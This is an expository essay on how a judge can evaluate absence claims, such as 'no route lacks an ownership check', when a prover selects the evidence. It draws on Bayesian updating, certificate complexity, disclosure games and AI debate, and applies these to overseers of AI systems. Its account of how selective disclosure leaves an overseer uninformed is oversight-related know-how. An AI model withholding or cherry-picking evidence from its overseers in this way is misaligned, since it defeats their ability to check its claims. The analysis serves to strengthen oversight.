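# Proving that something is absent when an overseer sees only part of the evidence

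## Absence claims and the overseer who sees only part of the evidence

An absence claim is a claim that nothing of a stated kind exists in a stated place, such as that a summary omits no important fact or that no step in a proof is wrong. Auditors, code reviewers and people who supervise AI systems have to accept or reject such claims, usually after seeing only a small part of the material, often chosen by someone else. A single flaw in that part is enough to disprove the claim, but finding none confirms the claim only for the part they saw.

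Suppose a web application has 200 routes. A route is an address where the application answers requests, and the code that produces the answer. The developer says that no route returns a record, such as an invoice or a support ticket, without checking that the caller owns it. A reviewer has to decide whether this is true but has time to read only 20 routes.

The developer is the *prover*, who knows more and argues for a claim. The reviewer is the *judge*, who must decide whether the claim is true. Either could be a human or an AI system. The 200 routes are the *domain*, the full set of places where the thing could be, and the 20 readings are the *reveal budget*. If the developer chooses which 20 routes the reviewer reads, the reviewer sees *selected evidence*, which is picked by a party with an interest in the verdict rather than at random. Sometimes an *opponent* also takes part. This is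 a second informed party who gains when the judge rejects the claim, such as a security engineer who knows the code as well as the developer does and earns a bonus for each unguarded route. An opponent who knows of an unguarded route needs only one reading to win. An honest developer would need all 200 readings for a *certificate*, evidence that settles the claim whatever the unread items contain.

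Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, collected 30 published access-control flaws from 25 open-source applications, which had a median of 220 routes and a maximum of 999. Their example is a route that takes an invoice number from the request, confirms that the caller has logged in, and returns the invoice, so any logged-in user can read anybody's invoice by supplying its number. The same code would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents, and harmless in this one if other code had already restricted callers to their own invoices. Duarte and colleagues therefore describe a missing check as "a claim about the whole application, not about a line". For simplicity, we use "reading a route" to mean reading everything that a request to it passes through, so 20 readings settle 20 routes.

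### Four statements that are easy to confuse

"There is none" is about the domain. "None was found" is about a search, and means that someone looked and reported nothing. "None was shown" is about what reached the judge, and "the record mentions none" is about a document. Each claim can be true while the next is false, and the last can be true while the first is false.

- There is none, but a search reported one. All 200 routes are sound, and a scanner flags route 57 because the check sits in a helper file that the scanner did not follow. False alarms of this sort are a live possibility with real tools. When Duarte and colleagues had an AI verifier go over the findings of their own system, it confirmed 51% of them.
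- None was found, but one was shown. The developer went through the code, noticed nothing, and included route 112 among the 20 for the reviewer. Route 112 does have a check, which compares the wrong account. The flaw is on the reviewer's screen and nobody has recognised it.
- None was shown, but the record mentions one. The reviewer's 20 routes are fine, while the developer's issue tracker has an open ticket about route 143.
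- The record mentions none, but there is one. The tracker is empty because nobody ever opened route 188.

People can know that evidence has been withheld from them even when they can't see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was assessing how much AI speeds up research at the AI developer Anthropic, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and did. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, which puts them in a better position than the reviewer who has never heard of the ticket about route 143.

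The mistake to worry about is concluding that the domain contains no flaw because the document mentions none. A judge can safely draw that conclusion only by knowing that the searcher checked every route, would have recognised the flaw, and would have written it down. Often nobody even knows how much was searched. Duarte and colleagues observe that an AI agent asked to look for access-control flaws in a code repository reads whichever parts draw its attention and leaves no record of what it did not read. Its report would look the same whether it had examined route 188 and found no flaw or had never opened the file.

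### When finding nothing counts as evidence

The popular maxims that nobody can prove a negative and that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence are both too strong. If they were true, a reviewer would have no hope of establishing that something is absent.

The philosopher Steven Hales disputed the maxim that you can't prove a negative in a short essay, *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005). The law of non-contradiction, which holds that nothing is both true and false, is itself a negative, and logicians can prove it. Any provable claim can also be turned into a provable negative by double negation: whoever proves P has also proved that P is not false. The developer's claim can likewise be worded either way. "No route lacks a check" means the same as "every route has a check", and a reviewer who has read only 20 routes has settled neither. The difficulty comes from the 180 routes that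 the reviewer has not read, not from the word "no".

Hales also offers a proof that there have never been unicorns. If unicorns had existed, there would be evidence in the fossil record; there is no such evidence; therefore unicorns never existed. The argument is valid, but its second premise is an absence claim about the entire fossil record, and its first assumes that unicorns would have left traces. That kind of assumption can be wrong. Fossils of the coelacanth, a fish, stop in the Cretaceous, and biologists thought it long extinct until a living one was found off South Africa in 1938. Hales grants that he has only asserted his premises, and replies that nobody can prove every premise of every argument without going on forever. That is a fair point about logic, but it is little help to the reviewer, who lacks the premise in question.

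He is also right that a failed search for Bigfoot falls short of certainty for the same reason any inductive argument does, whether its conclusion is positive or negative. But capturing one Bigfoot would settle whether Bigfoot exists, while searching one forest and finding nothing would not.

What a failed search is worth is a question about probability, and Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, works it out. Let H be the hypothesis that the thing exists, and suppose that a searcher is more likely to find evidence of it if H is true than if H is false. Then finding nothing is more likely if H is false, and so finding nothing must lower the probability of H. In the odds form of Bayes' rule:

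odds of H after finding nothing = odds of H before × P(nothing found, if H is true) ÷ P(nothing found, if H is false)

The maxim about absence of evidence is therefore false whenever the judge was not already certain of H and a real search took place. Someone who never looks at the snow around the cabin will see no bear tracks whether or not a bear has come by, so the two probabilities are equal and the odds don't change.

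Stephens adds that this shows which way belief should move, but not how far. That depends on the fraction, which is small only if the searcher *would probably have found the thing had it existed*. If the chance of discovery was 1%, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the thing exists by about 0.99, so someone who still relies on the maxim makes only a small error.

The access-control flaws give a numerical case. Suppose that the application has either one unguarded route or none, and that the reviewer thinks the two equally likely. Duarte and colleagues tried several kinds of search on their 30 known flaws. ABSENTIA, their own system, directs AI agents through an application route by route, and it found 19. An agent running on the same AI model without that direction found 3. CodeQL and Semgrep, two scanners that match code against rules written in advance, found none. If those rates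 stand in for the chance that a search would find the unguarded route, an empty result leaves the reviewer here:

| What turned up nothing | Chance of finding the flaw if it exists | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a flaw afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABSENTIA | 19 in 30 | 0.37 | 27% |
| Agent without direction | 3 in 30 | 0.90 | 47% |
| CodeQL or Semgrep | 0 in 30 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Reviewer reading 20 routes drawn at random | 20 in 200 | 0.90 | 47% |
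| Reviewer reading 20 routes that a developer chose so as to avoid the flaw | 0 | 1.00 | 50% |

The rates are rough proxies, since flaws already found and published may be easier to find than those still in the code. False alarms do not change the fraction if they arise independently of real flaws, because they then make an empty result rarer in the same proportion for sound and unsound applications.

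The last row of the table corresponds to an example in Stephens. Normally a lack of tracks in the snow is evidence that no bear has visited. But suppose that a friend is staying at the cabin who likes to cover up bear tracks and always does so. Now there will be no tracks either way, and their absence tells the owner nothing. Stephens files this under a requirement of total evidence: a judge must take into account everything known about how the evidence came to be there, the friend included. The reviewer who reads 20 clean routes and forgets who picked them has left out the friend. (What the reviewer may infer from the prover's choice itself is a further question.)

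*On the Absence of Evidence* (Tuzet, 2015) draws two distinctions from legal argument that apply well here. One is between absence of evidence, such as not knowing whether there are footprints in the snow, and negative evidence, such as having looked and found none. If a reviewer reads 20 of 200 routes and finds them sound, that reading provides negative evidence about those 20 but no evidence about the other 180. A reviewer could easily report this as "the review found no unguarded routes", which blurs the distinction.

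Negative evidence can also be weak. Tuzet recounts the American case of Robert Fuesting, whom the government charged with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute after discovering a large field of it on his property. Fuesting wanted his banker and his attorney to testify that his accounts and tax returns showed no large sums. The judge excluded the testimony because the lack of money had too many plausible explanations. A drug dealer might well have unremarkable bank accounts too, so the fraction in Bayes' rule stays close to 1.

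Tuzet also distinguishes concluding that something is so from deciding to treat it as so. A court that acquits for lack of evidence has not always concluded that the accused is innocent. It applies a presumption that is justified largely on practical grounds, above all the protection of individual liberty. Overseers need a similar default, because 20 readings will often leave them undecided. A company might refuse to release the application until the developer has accounted for all 200 routes, or it might release it unless somebody produces an unguarded one. The same evidence could lead to opposite outcomes under these two rules. A reviewer who blocks the release under the stricter rule need not believe that any route is unguarded.

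### Why overseers of AI see only part

AI systems produce and consume more material than their overseers can read. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) planned for questions too large to show a human, such as one about a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky or the whole internet. They proposed letting the AI systems reveal small pieces, on the condition that nobody can fake a piece.

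They proposed *AI debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who picks the winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose anything the other has got wrong or withheld. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compares debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is correct only half the time. In the example of the 200 routes, only the developer argues to the reviewer under consultancy, and debate adds the security engineer to argue the other side.

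Debaters in such experiments can reveal little to the judge. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges answered questions about short stories they had not read, which averaged about 27,700 characters. Each debater could quote up to 250 verified characters a turn, so the two together could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story per round. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater three turns and told them to use at most 100 words in each, to hold the attention of human judges.

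Some cases are hard to judge even when the judge sees all the material. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), judges saw the whole problem and the whole proposed answer but had difficulty checking the answer. More skill would help a judge with that task, but even a highly skilled judge who reads only 20 of 200 routes can't learn from them what is in the other 180.

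Outside the laboratory, overseers see only part of the evidence mostly because they lack time. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company that has been committed since mid-2025 to doubling the number of code changes each engineer gets accepted. Reviewers typically work from a diff, which shows the lines a change adds or deletes, so they don't see a check that nobody wrote.

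Some absence claims about AI have a domain that nobody could list. A heading in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reads "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", where misalignment means, roughly, that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. This claim covers whatever the models might do in situations that no one has tested. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined that part of the report from outside in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to redact their review and redacted nothing. But they based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so Anthropic, the prover, had chosen all the evidence they saw.

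## Why one example proves presence but not absence

Complexity theorists, who study how much work it takes to answer a question, have an exact version of the developer's disadvantage. In it, each route is a bit, 1 if the route is bad (it lacks a working ownership check) and 0 if it is sound, so an application with 200 routes is a string of 200 bits. "At least one route is bad" is a function of that string that equals 1 if any bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Kayal, Laplante and colleagues (2026), in *Certification complexity of Boolean functions*, define a certificate as the values of some of the bits that are enough to fix the function's value, whatever the other bits are. The *certificate complexity* of the function on a given string is the size of the smallest certificate for that string.

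If route 57 is bad, its bit alone is a certificate that at least one route is bad, because the claim stays true whatever the other 199 bits are. The certificate would still be one bit if the application had two million routes.

If all n routes are sound, the smallest certificate that none is bad contains all n. A smaller one would leave out at least one route, say route 188. The routes the developer revealed would look the same whether route 188 was sound or bad, so they can't prove that no route is bad. The same is true of any other route the developer might leave out.

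It makes no difference if the reviewer picks the routes, even one at a time in the light of what the earlier ones contained. As Kayal and colleagues point out, the items that a deterministic procedure reads before it accepts themselves form a certificate, so on a clean application it can't stop before route 200. (Theorists usually quote one figure per function, for the most expensive string. Here that figure is n, which hides the fact that one of the two answers costs only 1.)

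The two-worlds argument also works for other claims. In *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, Buhrman and de Wolf survey several measures of this kind, including *sensitivity*, the number of items that could each flip the answer if only that item changed. Every certificate must include all such items, because if one is left out, two worlds with different answers both fit the evidence. In a clean application, all 200 routes are such items, but when exactly one route is bad, only that route is.

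### Twenty clean routes, chosen or drawn

Few reviewers insist on certainty, so it matters how much a partial reading should change their beliefs. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that exactly one of the application's 200 routes is bad, with each equally likely to be the bad one, and a 70% chance that none are. The reviewer then reads 20 routes and finds them all sound.

Let p be the prior probability of a bad route, n the number of routes and k the number read. If the reviewer draws the k routes at random, the draw misses an existing bad route with probability (n − k)/n. If there is no bad route, the draw is certain to be clean. Bayes' rule then gives

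P(bad route exists, after k clean random readings) = p(n − k)/n ÷ [p(n − k)/n + (1 − p)] = p(n − k) ÷ (n − pk)

With p = 0.3, n = 200 and k = 20 this is 54/194, or about 28%.

A developer who knows where the bad route is and always shows k clean ones is like the friend who covers up the bear tracks. As long as k is less than n, both probabilities in Bayes' rule are 1:

P(bad route exists, after the developer shows k clean routes) = p × 1 ÷ [p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1] = p

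| Routes read, all clean | Developer picks clean ones | Reviewer draws at random |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 27.8% |
| 100 | 30% | 17.6% |
| 180 | 30% | 4.1% |
| 199 | 30% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% |

In the row for 199, the reviewer has read all but one of the routes, yet the probability of a flaw is still 30%. Each route started with a 0.15% chance of being the flawed one, and now the whole 30% falls on the one route that the developer kept back.

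In the random column, twenty readings also lower the reviewer's estimate only slightly, from 30% to 28%. A reviewer who wants a two-in-three chance of catching a single bad route has to read 134 of the 200. Random reading works far better against common flaws, which auditors' sampling bounds mostly address.

People who resist the constant 30% are usually making the mistake behind the Monty Hall puzzle. One of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat. Door 1 still has a one-in-three chance of hiding the car, because the host was going to reveal a goat whatever was behind it, and door 2 now has a two-thirds chance (assuming that the host picks evenly when both of the other doors hide goats). The mistake is to treat doors 1 and 2 as equally likely. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald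 and Halpern, 2014) traces it to updating in a "naive" space, which contains the possible positions of the car but not the protocol by which the host chooses a door. A reviewer should update on "a developer who knew which routes were sound showed me these 20", which gives 30%, rather than on "these 20 routes are sound", which gives 28%.

Grünwald and Halpern also discuss a condition under which the naive method is safe, which statisticians call *coarsening at random*. An observation must be equally likely in every world compatible with it. A random draw meets this condition because any particular set of 20 routes is as likely to come up in a clean application as in one whose bad route lies outside the set. The developer's choice violates it because a developer with one bad route to avoid chooses from 199 routes instead of 200, which makes each particular clean set 200/180 times as likely.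 This exactly cancels the factor of 180/200 by which the naive method lowers the odds of a bad route.

This calculation assumes that the developer picks at random among the clean routes. If the developer instead shows the first 20 in alphabetical order, and swaps in the 21st when one of those is bad, then seeing the first 20 lowers the reviewer's probability of a flaw to 28%, just as a random draw would, but seeing a swap proves that there is a flaw. The right answer therefore depends on a rule that the reviewer may not know. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) treats this problem as a game between a quizmaster, who chooses what to reveal, and a contestant, who has to do as well as possible in the worst case. Here the worst case is a developer whose choice carries no information about whether a flaw exists, and a reviewer who prepares for that developer stays at 30%.

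Once a bad route turns up, the probability that one exists is 100%, provided nobody faked it. It doesn't matter whether the route came from a random draw or from an opponent who spent a month looking for the worst one.

### When the judge has everything and still cannot check it

So far the difficulty has been that the reviewer can't see the routes. In other problems the judge has the complete question, but the domain is too large to search. The standard example is a Boolean formula, which combines true-or-false variables using "and", "or" and "not". The formula is *satisfiable* if some assignment of values to its variables makes it true. With 200 variables there are 2^200 assignments, about 1.6 × 10^60. If one of them works, the prover can write down its 200 values and the judge can check them almost at once. The claim that the formula is unsatisfiable is an absence claim, since it is true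 only if all 2^200 assignments fail.

The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time are bounded by a polynomial in the size of the question. The class *coNP* contains the questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. Satisfiability is in NP and unsatisfiability is in coNP, because a satisfying assignment is a short proof that the answer is "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second.

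Some unsatisfiable formulas have very short proofs. If one part of a formula requires the first variable to be true and another part requires it to be false, those two parts are enough to rule out all 2^200 assignments. The two-worlds argument doesn't show that proofs of unsatisfiability must be long, because it needs an unread item that could be either good or bad, and the formula already determines the result of every assignment. Whether every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof is an open question.

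Cook and Reckhow tied that question to the two classes through tautologies, formulas that are true under every assignment. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a tautology. They showed, as *The Weak Rank Principle* (2026) restates it, that some proof system has a polynomially short proof of every tautology if and only if NP = coNP. Researchers have mostly worked on the problem one proof system at a time. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) describes the field's goal as finding tautologies that need very long proofs in natural proof systems. A tautology that needs long proofs in one system may still have short proofs in another.

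Most theorists think that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, where P is the class of questions that a computer can answer outright in polynomial time. Swapping "yes" and "no" in a question in P gives another question in P, so if P and NP were equal, NP and coNP would be equal too. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and does not expect to live to see a proof that they differ. He explains that such a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, which makes "P does not equal NP" an absence claim too. A commenter objected that people could once have said the same of the Kepler conjecture, according to which no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the familiar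 stacking of oranges. Mathematicians eventually proved it, even though there are infinitely many arrangements to rule out.

Until recently, many arguments that a problem is hard relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI announced a refutation in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm handles formulas built from clauses of any fixed size, and that with n variables it takes roughly 2 to the power of n log log n/√(log n) time. For large enough unsatisfiable formulas of this type, a record of the algorithm's run is therefore a proof of unsatisfiability much shorter than a list of all the assignments. The length of that record still grows faster than any polynomial in n,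 so the question about NP and coNP remains open. Results that assumed the hypothesis are now unsupported, though they may still be true.

### "Some" and "every"

A claim that something is absent is hard to prove because it covers every item in a domain. The difficulty arises only when the state of one item implies nothing about the state of another. Many affirmative claims are also hard to prove.

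To prove that most routes are safe, the developer has to show 101 safe routes out of 200, because if they show only 100, the rest might all be bad. An opponent has to show 100 bad routes to disprove it. Neither can do this with a budget of 20 readings. Proving that exactly one route is bad takes all 200 readings, because it means showing both that a bad route exists and that there are no others.

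Some claims combine "some" and "every" so that either side can make its case with fairly few readings. Kayal and colleagues use a function called Tribes, which divides the items into blocks and checks whether every block contains at least one 1. Suppose that the 200 routes sit in 20 folders of ten, and the developer claims that no folder is without a documented route. Although this is worded as an absence claim, the developer can prove it with one documented route from each folder. That takes 20 readings, exactly as many as the reviewer can make. If the claim is false, an opponent can refute it by showing that all ten routes in a single folder are undocumented.

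Absence can also be easier to prove when the judge knows a rule that links the items. Suppose an application keeps an alphabetical list of its public routes, and the developer says that "invoices/export" is not on it. The developer can prove this by showing that entry 41 is "invoices/delete" and entry 42 is "invoices/list", however long the list is. Cryptographers build proofs of absence on the same idea, by making the prover commit to a sorted list in advance. A known total can also prove absence. If a bank confirms that a company paid out $50,000 in March, and the company produces three payments that add up to $50,000, there was no fourth. Other rules barely reduce the checking needed. If the reviewer knows that the number of bad routes is even, they still need 199 clean readings instead of 200, because after 198 the last two could both be bad.

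The definition of a certificate allows for such rules. Kayal and colleagues let a function be defined on only some of the possible strings, so a certificate has to fix the answer only for the completions that the rule permits. These rules exclude the second world in the two-worlds argument, because a list with "invoices/export" somewhere after entry 42 would not be alphabetical, and a fourth payment would push the total above $50,000.

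But the judge has to know that the rule holds, and that can be as hard to establish as the original claim. "This list is sorted" means that no neighbouring pair is out of order, an absence claim about 199 pairs in a list of 200. Somebody has to check all of them once. After that, each question about what is missing from the list requires looking at only two entries, so the full check is worthwhile if there are many such questions. A developer can do something similar by moving the ownership check into one piece of code that every request passes through. The reviewer then has one check to read instead of 200, but still needs a way to know that no route bypasses it.

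## What silence shows when a party chooses the evidence

A judge can sometimes conclude that a thing doesn't exist because nobody produced it. In *State v. Simons* (1845), an American court heard a case against a man accused of selling spirits without a licence. The prosecution offered no evidence that Simons lacked a licence, but Simons didn't produce one, and the court held that this was enough to conclude that he had none. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, cite the case as an example of a court relying on what a party failed to show. The inference needs four premises:

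1. Simons would know whether he had a licence.
2. He could show it to the court.
3. He would gain by showing it.
4. The court knows all this.

If these hold, a Simons with a licence would have shown it, so his silence is strong evidence that he had none.

Now take the developer who claims that no route is bad and shows the reviewer no bad route. The developer may know of a bad route and could easily show it, but would lose the argument by doing so. The premise about gain fails, so the silence is no more informative than clean snow around the cabin of the friend who covers up bear tracks. (An opponent would gain by showing a bad route, so an opponent's silence is a different matter.)

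The developer has also not shown that all 200 routes are sound. The premise about gain holds here, since an honest developer would gain from showing this. But the developer can't show it, because the reviewer will read only 20 routes.

An overseer might try to change the developer's financial incentives. Bull and Watson study contracts under which a court moves money between two parties according to the documents they present. Suppose a log of a data leak exists only if some route is bad, and only the developer has it. The customer wants a contract under which the developer pays $50,000 if a route is bad and nothing otherwise. No such contract works, because the developer would lose the money only by handing over the log. A contract can get the developer to hand over the log only if doing so loses the developer no money or earns it some, as a bounty does. With a bounty, silence would be some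 evidence that no route is bad, but the developer would earn more from a flawed application than from a sound one.

Ordering the developer to hand over the log doesn't solve the problem either, because if nothing arrives, the court can't tell whether the developer is hiding the log or never had it. An auditor of an AI company has the same difficulty with material the company may be withholding.

### How silence unravels

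When a party gains by showing good evidence, its silence can reveal a great deal. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed this in 1981 for what are now called disclosure games, in which an informed sender decides what evidence to show a receiver. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) surveys the research that followed.

Suppose that a laboratory grades software from 1 to 5, that the five grades are equally common, and that every seller has a certificate stating the grade. A seller can show the certificate or keep quiet, but can't forge one. The buyer pays a price equal to the grade he expects. If all the sellers start out silent, the buyer expects the average grade, 3, and the silence then falls apart:

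| Round | Grades still silent | Price for a silent seller | Who gains by showing a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | Sellers with grades 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Sellers with grade 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | Sellers with grade 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Economists call this *unravelling*. The rounds are only a convenient way to find where the process stops. In any group of silent sellers with different grades, the best ones are above the group's average and would do better to disclose their grades, so no such group can last. The buyer ends up correctly assuming the worst that the evidence allows.

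Under that policy of assuming the worst, the reviewer of the 200 routes would have to refuse every developer, honest or not. After 20 sound routes, the worst case is that the other 180 are all bad, and an honest developer has no readings left to rule that out.

Unravelling can also fail when the receiver only says yes or no. Suppose the price is fixed at 2.5 and the buyer only decides whether to buy. Since the average grade is 3, he might buy from everyone without asking for a certificate. A seller with grade 5 then has no reason to show one, and the buyer also buys the 1s and 2s. If he refused silent sellers instead, everyone with a grade of 3 or more would show a certificate. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. A company that releases software unless somebody objects may be getting the first outcome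 when it could have had the second.

### Senders who may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In his model, some managers have no such information and can't prove that they have none.

Take 100 software sellers, 20 with each grade, and suppose that only half of the sellers in each grade ever went to the laboratory. The 50 without certificates have to stay silent, and their grades average 3. Sellers with certificates for 4 or 5 show them, as before. That leaves 80 silent sellers with an average grade of 2.63, so the ten with certificates for 3 show theirs too. Now 70 sellers are silent:

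- 50 without certificates, whose grades add up to 150
- 10 hiding a grade of 1, which add 10
- 10 hiding a grade of 2, which add 20

The average is 180/70, or about 2.57. A seller with a certificate for 2 does better by hiding it, and the unravelling stops there. In general, if v is the sender's grade, the cut-off v* is the solution of

v* = average of v among senders who have no evidence or have v ≤ v*

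and Ben-Porath and colleagues note that there is always exactly one. If 90% of the sellers had certificates, the cut-off would fall to 1.71 and only those with a grade of 1 would hide theirs.

In Dye's model, silence is still evidence of a low grade, but weaker evidence. Among the 70 silent sellers, 57% have a grade of 1 or 2, compared with 40% of all sellers. This hurts sellers who have good software but no certificate. A seller with grade 5 who never went to the laboratory gets 2.57 and can't do anything about it, because "I have no certificate" is itself an absence claim.

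Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, describes a case where the receiver doesn't know how much evidence there could be. New hedge funds trade with their own money before they take outside investors. The manager later shows investors the trading record, but can drop any number of the earliest weeks. Investors don't know when trading began, so a record of any length might leave out earlier losses. Jiang finds that managers sometimes include early losses they could have cut. Including them makes the record longer, which counts in the manager's favour because a manager with a short record can't produce a long one.

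An overseer who handles many cases may not be able to catch people who hide evidence by checking how often they produce it, as Banerjee and Chen (2022) show in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*. In their example, a plaintiff's damages are low, medium or high, and a certain document rules out low damages. The plaintiff has it in 60% of medium cases and 40% of high ones. A plaintiff with medium damages who wants the court to believe they are high can withhold the document in a third of the cases where they have it, so that it appears 40% of the time, as it would if damages were high. Withholding can't make a document appear more often. A developer who knows of many flaws can therefore report as few as a developer who knows of hardly any, but the second developer can't report as many as the first without inventing flaws.

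### Evidence that a party cannot show all at once

In Dye's model, the problem is that the receiver doesn't know what the sender has. A reveal budget causes a different problem, and explaining it requires a definition. An *evidence structure* lists, for each possible state of the world s, the set E(s) of messages that a party can present in that state. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, use the example of an archaeologist who may have found a rare coin. If he found it, he can show the coin or show nothing. If he didn't, he can only show nothing. A message proves that the true state is one in which that message is available, so showing the coin proves that he found it, but showing nothing doesn't prove whether he did.

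Bull and Watson call an evidence structure *normal* if every state s has a message m in E(s) with this property:

if m is also available in a state t, then E(s) ⊆ E(t)

Under normality, one message proves as much as presenting all the evidence would. The coin example satisfies this condition, but an archaeologist without the coin still can't prove that he lacks it. Normality removes limits on presenting evidence, but no evidence exists that would show he doesn't have the coin.

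Suppose an application has two routes and the reviewer will read only one. If both are sound, the developer can show that route 1 is sound or that route 2 is, but not both. The message "route 1 is sound" is also available when only route 2 is bad, but then the developer can't show that route 2 is sound. The same holds with the routes swapped. Neither message can stand in for both, so the structure isn't normal. If the reviewer reads both routes, the message "both are sound" can stand in for the other two. With 200 routes, a message is a set of up to 20 readings, and the same problem arises at any budget below 200.

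The structure also isn't normal when a route is bad, because one reading can't give the full state of both routes. But someone who wants to refute the developer doesn't need the full state, since "route 2 is bad" is enough.

How often normality holds in practice is debatable. Bull and Watson argue that it commonly does, and a litigant who can bring a whole box of documents to court satisfies it. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, call it an idealisation in which time and other constraints don't limit what a party presents. The idealisation is a poor fit for an overseer who can't read the whole box.

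Random requests can make up for some of the loss. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, one type of agent has two documents and the other types have only one of them. Anyone who claims to have both must produce whichever one a coin toss selects, and receives $1 for producing it or pays a $10 fine for failing. An agent with one document would lose $4.50 on average by making the claim, so only an agent with both will make it. Not making the claim is therefore evidence that the agent lacks one of the documents, because an agent with both would gain $1 by making it.

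A reviewer could treat the developer the same way. If one of 200 routes is bad, a reviewer who reads 20 at random will find it 10% of the time, so the fine has to exceed nine times what approval is worth to the developer. Ben-Porath and colleagues consider such large fines unnatural in many settings. A fine also deters only a developer who knows about the bad route.

### Checking one of two facts

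Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who can't impose fines. In one of their examples, an employer has time to interview only one of a candidate's two previous employers. Let x and y be the candidate's performance in the two jobs, independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The employer wants to hire if x + y is at least 1. The candidate knows both numbers and wants the job regardless.

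Suppose that the employer hires anyone who can point to a job with a performance of at least z, where z is between 1/2 and 1, and checks that job. On a square of all the possible pairs (x, y), the employer's mistakes form three triangles:

- Good candidates with both values below z fill a triangle with two sides of length 2z − 1, which has area (2z − 1)²/2.
- Bad candidates with one value of at least z fill two triangles with sides of length 1 − z, which have a combined area of (1 − z)².

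The probability of a mistake is therefore (2z − 1)²/2 + (1 − z)². Its derivative is 6z − 4, so it is lowest at z = 2/3. The employer should hire if the value shown is at least 2/3, and will then be wrong with probability 1/18 + 1/9 = 1/6. Hiring whenever the value shown is above 1/2 would be wrong with probability 1/4, which is no better than ignoring the candidate's choice and always checking the first job.

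*A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) explains why the employer would want to stick to this rule. A candidate shows the better of the two jobs. If its value is t, the other is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to t, so the chance that the two add up to at least 1 is (2t − 1)/t, which reaches one half at t = 2/3. A candidate who shows 0.6 deserves to be hired only a third of the time. If the employer had picked one of the two jobs at random and found 0.6, the chance would have been 60%.

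A well-chosen rule can help a listener learn a lot from evidence the speaker selects. In another of their examples, each of five facts supports the speaker with probability 1/2, the listener wants to accept if at least three do, and the speaker can show only two. A listener who accepts any two supporting facts is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases. The listener does better by dividing the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accepting only a pair from the same group. Any three facts include such a pair, so a speaker with a real majority can always show one. A speaker with exactly two supporting facts has such a pair in only 4 of those 10 cases, so the listener is wrong in 4 of the 32 cases, the lowest number possible. Under this rule, a speaker who offers one fact from each group reveals that they had no supporting pair from the same group.

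### When both facts must be clean

Now the claim is one of absence, that neither of two routes is bad. Each route is sound with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and the reviewer can check only one. The reviewer wants to approve only if both are sound. Always refusing is therefore wrong only when both are sound, which happens 1/4 of the time. Could a cleverer rule do better?

Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 paper has a lower-bound argument, the *L-principle*, that settles this. Consider three developers: one with two sound routes, one whose only bad route is route 2, and one whose only bad route is route 1. Whatever the honest developer says, the reviewer must do one of these things:

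- Refuse, which is a mistake about the honest developer.
- Check route 1 and approve. The developer whose only bad route is route 2 could have said the same thing and won approval.
- Check route 2 and approve. The developer whose only bad route is route 1 could have done so.
- Approve without checking, which lets both of the others through.

The chances of a mistake about the three developers therefore add up to at least 1, even if the reviewer makes some decisions at random. Each of the three cases has probability 1/4, so the overall error is at least 1/4, and no rule does better than always refusing. By the same argument, applied to trios of job candidates, no rule for the employer has an error below 1/6.

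The result depends on how common bad routes are. If each route is sound with probability c, the same argument gives a minimum error of c² or c(1 − c), whichever is smaller:

| Rule | Error if c = 0.5 | Error if c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 25% | 81% |
| Always approve | 75% | 19% |
| Approve if the developer shows one sound route of their choice | 50% | 18% |
| Approve if a route picked by the reviewer's coin toss is sound | 25% | 9% |
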